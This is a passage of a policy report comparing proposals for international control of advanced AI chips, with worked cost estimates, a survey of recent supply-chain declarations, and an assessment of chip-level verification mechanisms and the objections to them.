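The joint project resembles the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs and benefit according to what they contribute. Belfield compares it with private and national projects on seven qualities and ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Governments could supervise training more easily at one secure site than at several companies, but they would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars together and agree on who controls the result.

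The Secure Chips Agreement would formally divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. Belfield expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent this if they lack a safety regime. The reply is that American export controls already divide countries, and the agreement would give excluded ones a way to gain access. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

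### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser network of democracies without a treaty. Members could recognize one another's safety tests, so a developer that had tested a model in Britain would not have to repeat the tests in Japan. They could also agree on common rules for publishing safety information and reporting incidents. Members would get preferential access to chips, as allies did under the AI Diffusion Rule, but on terms they had negotiated. The only formal penalty would be less favorable access to chips.

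The researchers mainly want to keep most AI development in democracies. They argue that a clear lead over China would also make AI safer, because a close race puts pressure on democracies to cut corners. But such a lead would remove only part of that pressure, since American developers are also racing one another. Recognizing other members' tests could even lower standards if developers took their models to the most lenient member. The members could prevent this by first agreeing on a minimum test.

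| Proposal | Main thing checked | Who can join | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | A country's laws and how well it enforces them | Any country that meets the standards | Loss of AI inputs and of markets for AI products |
| Chips for Peace | How members apply shared standards | Most countries that accept the terms | Expulsion and loss of chips and models |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Safeguards at companies and data centers | Countries that the agency finds compliant | Loss of large chip shipments |
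| Coalition of democracies | Depends on what members agree | Democracies | Less favorable access to chips |

### A country with cheap power and no safety law

Suppose a country with cheap electricity and no AI safety law could attract ten data centers of 100 megawatts each. Each would bring it $200 million a year in taxes and profits on electricity. If the country passed a safety law, two of the ten would go elsewhere, and a regulator would cost $50 million a year:

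Without a law: 10 × $200 million = $2 billion a year

With a law: 8 × $200 million − $50 million = $1.55 billion a year

If nobody else cares about its safety rules, the country earns $450 million more a year without them. If every chip supplier refuses to sell to countries without a safety law, the country earns nothing without one, and joining the group is worth $1.55 billion a year.

Suppose one supplier then breaks the agreement and can spare enough chips for four data centers. Staying out brings in $800 million, about half as much as joining. The supplier would have to equip eight data centers to make staying out the better choice.

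Taiwan could easily leave the group and sell to a country that the group had refused to supply, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. The group would probably not survive its departure. South Korea would find it harder to leave because Samsung makes few of those chips. Both countries' factories need Dutch and American machines, so either government would have to expect retaliation. But if the other members did not punish the sales, they would lose orders while the buyer got its chips anyway, and they might start selling too. Trager and colleagues note that existing export control groups try to prevent this with a "no undercut" policy, which keeps a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter.

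China could also supply the country. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the ten sites would hold about 710,000 H100s, while Huawei's entire output for 2026 equals about 880,000:

710,000 ÷ 880,000 = 81 percent

Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so it is unlikely to send four-fifths of its chips abroad. A tenth of its output would equip about one site, which would earn the country only $200 million a year. That could change by the end of 2030, when Huawei would make the equivalent of at least 12 million H100s a year in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory. The ten sites would need about 6 percent of that output, so the country could stay out and still earn the full $2 billion.

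At that point, refusing imports would matter more than refusing chips. If 60 percent of the data centers' income came from customers in member countries, and those countries stopped buying, the country would earn:

$2 billion × 0.4 = $800 million

Joining would pay even better. Member countries would need to account for only about a quarter of the income for the threat to work. But they would have to identify which online services ran in the country, including services that resold its computing power under another name. Of the four proposals, only certification includes a ban on such imports, so it would hold up best if Chinese chips became plentiful.

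### What governments have signed

No government has adopted any of the four plans. Pax Silica, a supply chain initiative that the United States launched with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom on December 12, 2025, comes closest in membership. Qatar and the UAE joined next, according to the Hudson Institute. The EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy institute, counted 25 signatories by August.

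These members control most of the chokepoints in AI hardware, including American chip design, Korean memory and, through the EU, Dutch lithography. Taiwan was not among the seven founders.

The initiative's stated aims do not include model safety. ITIF describes the founding declaration as a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security. It reports that 35 countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which aims for wider access to AI, faster development and better digital infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* calls what is apparently the same statement a declaration on regulatory policy. None of these aims would commit a member to testing models or make its chip supply depend on having a safety law.

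The United States and nine partners later signed a San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but it is unclear how the members will pay for these commitments or monitor them. Better cargo checks might help enforce access rules by exposing some smuggled chips.

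Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step. They worry that Washington will focus on the Gulf states for data centers, and they see few signs of how it plans to use the wider group.

The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. France and Canada could not enforce the promise by withholding chips, because neither controls a chokepoint in chip production.

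Pax Silica's members could adopt the testing promise, turn it into a minimum standard and supply chips only to countries that met it. The US government would have to agree, and it has so far used Pax Silica to encourage AI development.

### Checks built into the chip

A group that made access to chips conditional on following safety rules would need to know where its chips were and, ideally, what their owners were doing with them. If the chips themselves could supply that information, the group could enforce the rules in any country that received the chips, even one with few inspectors.

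Location is the easiest fact to check, using the signal-timing test that the AI Diffusion Rule suggested. Suppose a supplier ships a chip to Johor and a smuggler moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from a server in Singapore. A signal through optical fiber would need at least:

2 × 2,600 kilometers ÷ 200 kilometers per millisecond = 26 milliseconds

A chip in Johor could reply in about a millisecond. A smuggler can delay the signal but not speed it up. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another computer in Johor cannot answer for it without that key.

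*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a software version of location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, using several dozen servers. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secure area that could sign the chip's replies to those servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

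A pending American bill, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips before companies ship them abroad. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The department would also study stronger mechanisms for later use. The bill regulates access to chips and does not cover the models that developers train on them.

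A location check would not reveal that a company in Beijing was renting a chip in Johor. Such a check would suit a certification system better, because the group would mainly need to know whether a chip was in a certified country.

Limiting what a chip does is harder. In one design, the chip has an allowance of operations that shrinks as it works. A regulator adds to the allowance by sending a digital licence, and the chip uses a built-in key to check that the licence is genuine. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops. In another version it drops to 1 percent of its normal speed. A chip might need 10,000 small security circuits of 40,000 transistors each, so that nobody could disable the check by altering a single part:

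10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion

If each licence covers 10²¹ operations for one chip, an H100 running at 40 percent of top speed would use up its licence in 29 days. A developer with 10,000 H100s would need new licences just as it reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the regulator could ask who had tested the model before granting them. The counter would include operations used to answer users' questions as well as those used for training, so an ordinary chatbot service would need licences too.

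A chip could also help a developer prove what it had done. During training, the chip's built-in software would regularly save a coded fingerprint of the model's weights. Inspectors could later repeat a small part of the declared training and check that the results matched. They would not have to examine every chip. If a tenth of the chips in a data center had worked on an undeclared model, an inspector who checked 44 at random would almost certainly find at least one of them:

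1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99 percent

This holds for a data center of almost any size, as long as nobody has tampered with the chips' records.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, recognizing training runs in cooperative data centers, on-site inspections |
| Near term | Location checks by software, a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
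| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' approval, built-in limits on linking chips together |

Some of the usable methods work only if the operator cooperates. Software has recognized training runs with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise a run. Cloud records also miss a run that a developer splits among several providers. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. Counters on the chips would help with both problems, because each chip would keep its own record wherever it was used.

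The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in January 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then China may make enough chips for many countries to do without licensed ones. A rule meant to work in the next few years would have to rely on simpler methods, such as location checks, a registry of chips, cloud records and inspections.

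### Objections to controls in chips

A government that bought chips with an off-switch would let someone abroad shut down its data centers. Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants with the host countries' consent and cannot switch the plants off. To address the problem, some designers would require a majority vote by a group of governments for each decision, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

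Suspicion alone can harm sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Countries that distrust licensed chips would have a reason to buy from Huawei once it had enough to sell. A location check requires much less trust than an off-switch, because it lets a foreign government see where a chip is but not shut it down.

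Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Someone who stole the key used to sign licences could run smuggled chips, or stop lawful ones from working by interfering with renewals. Protections built into chips can fail, as when researchers repeatedly broke into the secure area in Intel's processors.

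Ansari replies that the protection does not have to be perfect and depends on who is attacking. Signed software would stop most companies that only wanted to avoid a fee. Skilled criminals could extract secrets from some chips with commercially available equipment. A government laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be too expensive, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A government could do more damage by planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip.

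Officials could also abuse the controls. A president might withhold licences to win a trade dispute, much as China has used licences for rare earths, or large developers might persuade regulators to deny licences to smaller rivals. Requiring several governments to agree would make both harder, as would limiting the controls to the most advanced AI chips, which Belfield puts at less than 1 percent of high-end chips. Members would still need courts or an appeals body to decide whether a refusal was justified, since a chip can check only that a licence is genuine.

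These controls would not cover chips built without them. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and every new chip has an off-switch from some date. After three years, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total, so a developer that relied on them would fall behind the frontier. But older chips could still be used to do a great deal of harm. The 17.1 million H100-equivalents that the AI Index counted could supply 1,700 developers with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s each, enough to train a model above the European threshold.

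In Carnegie's model, operators replace chips after roughly four years, and a country outside the group could buy the used ones. Members could require licences for resale, as export controls already do for many destinations. They could also use software to check the location of the H100s already in service, but only where the owners agreed to install it.
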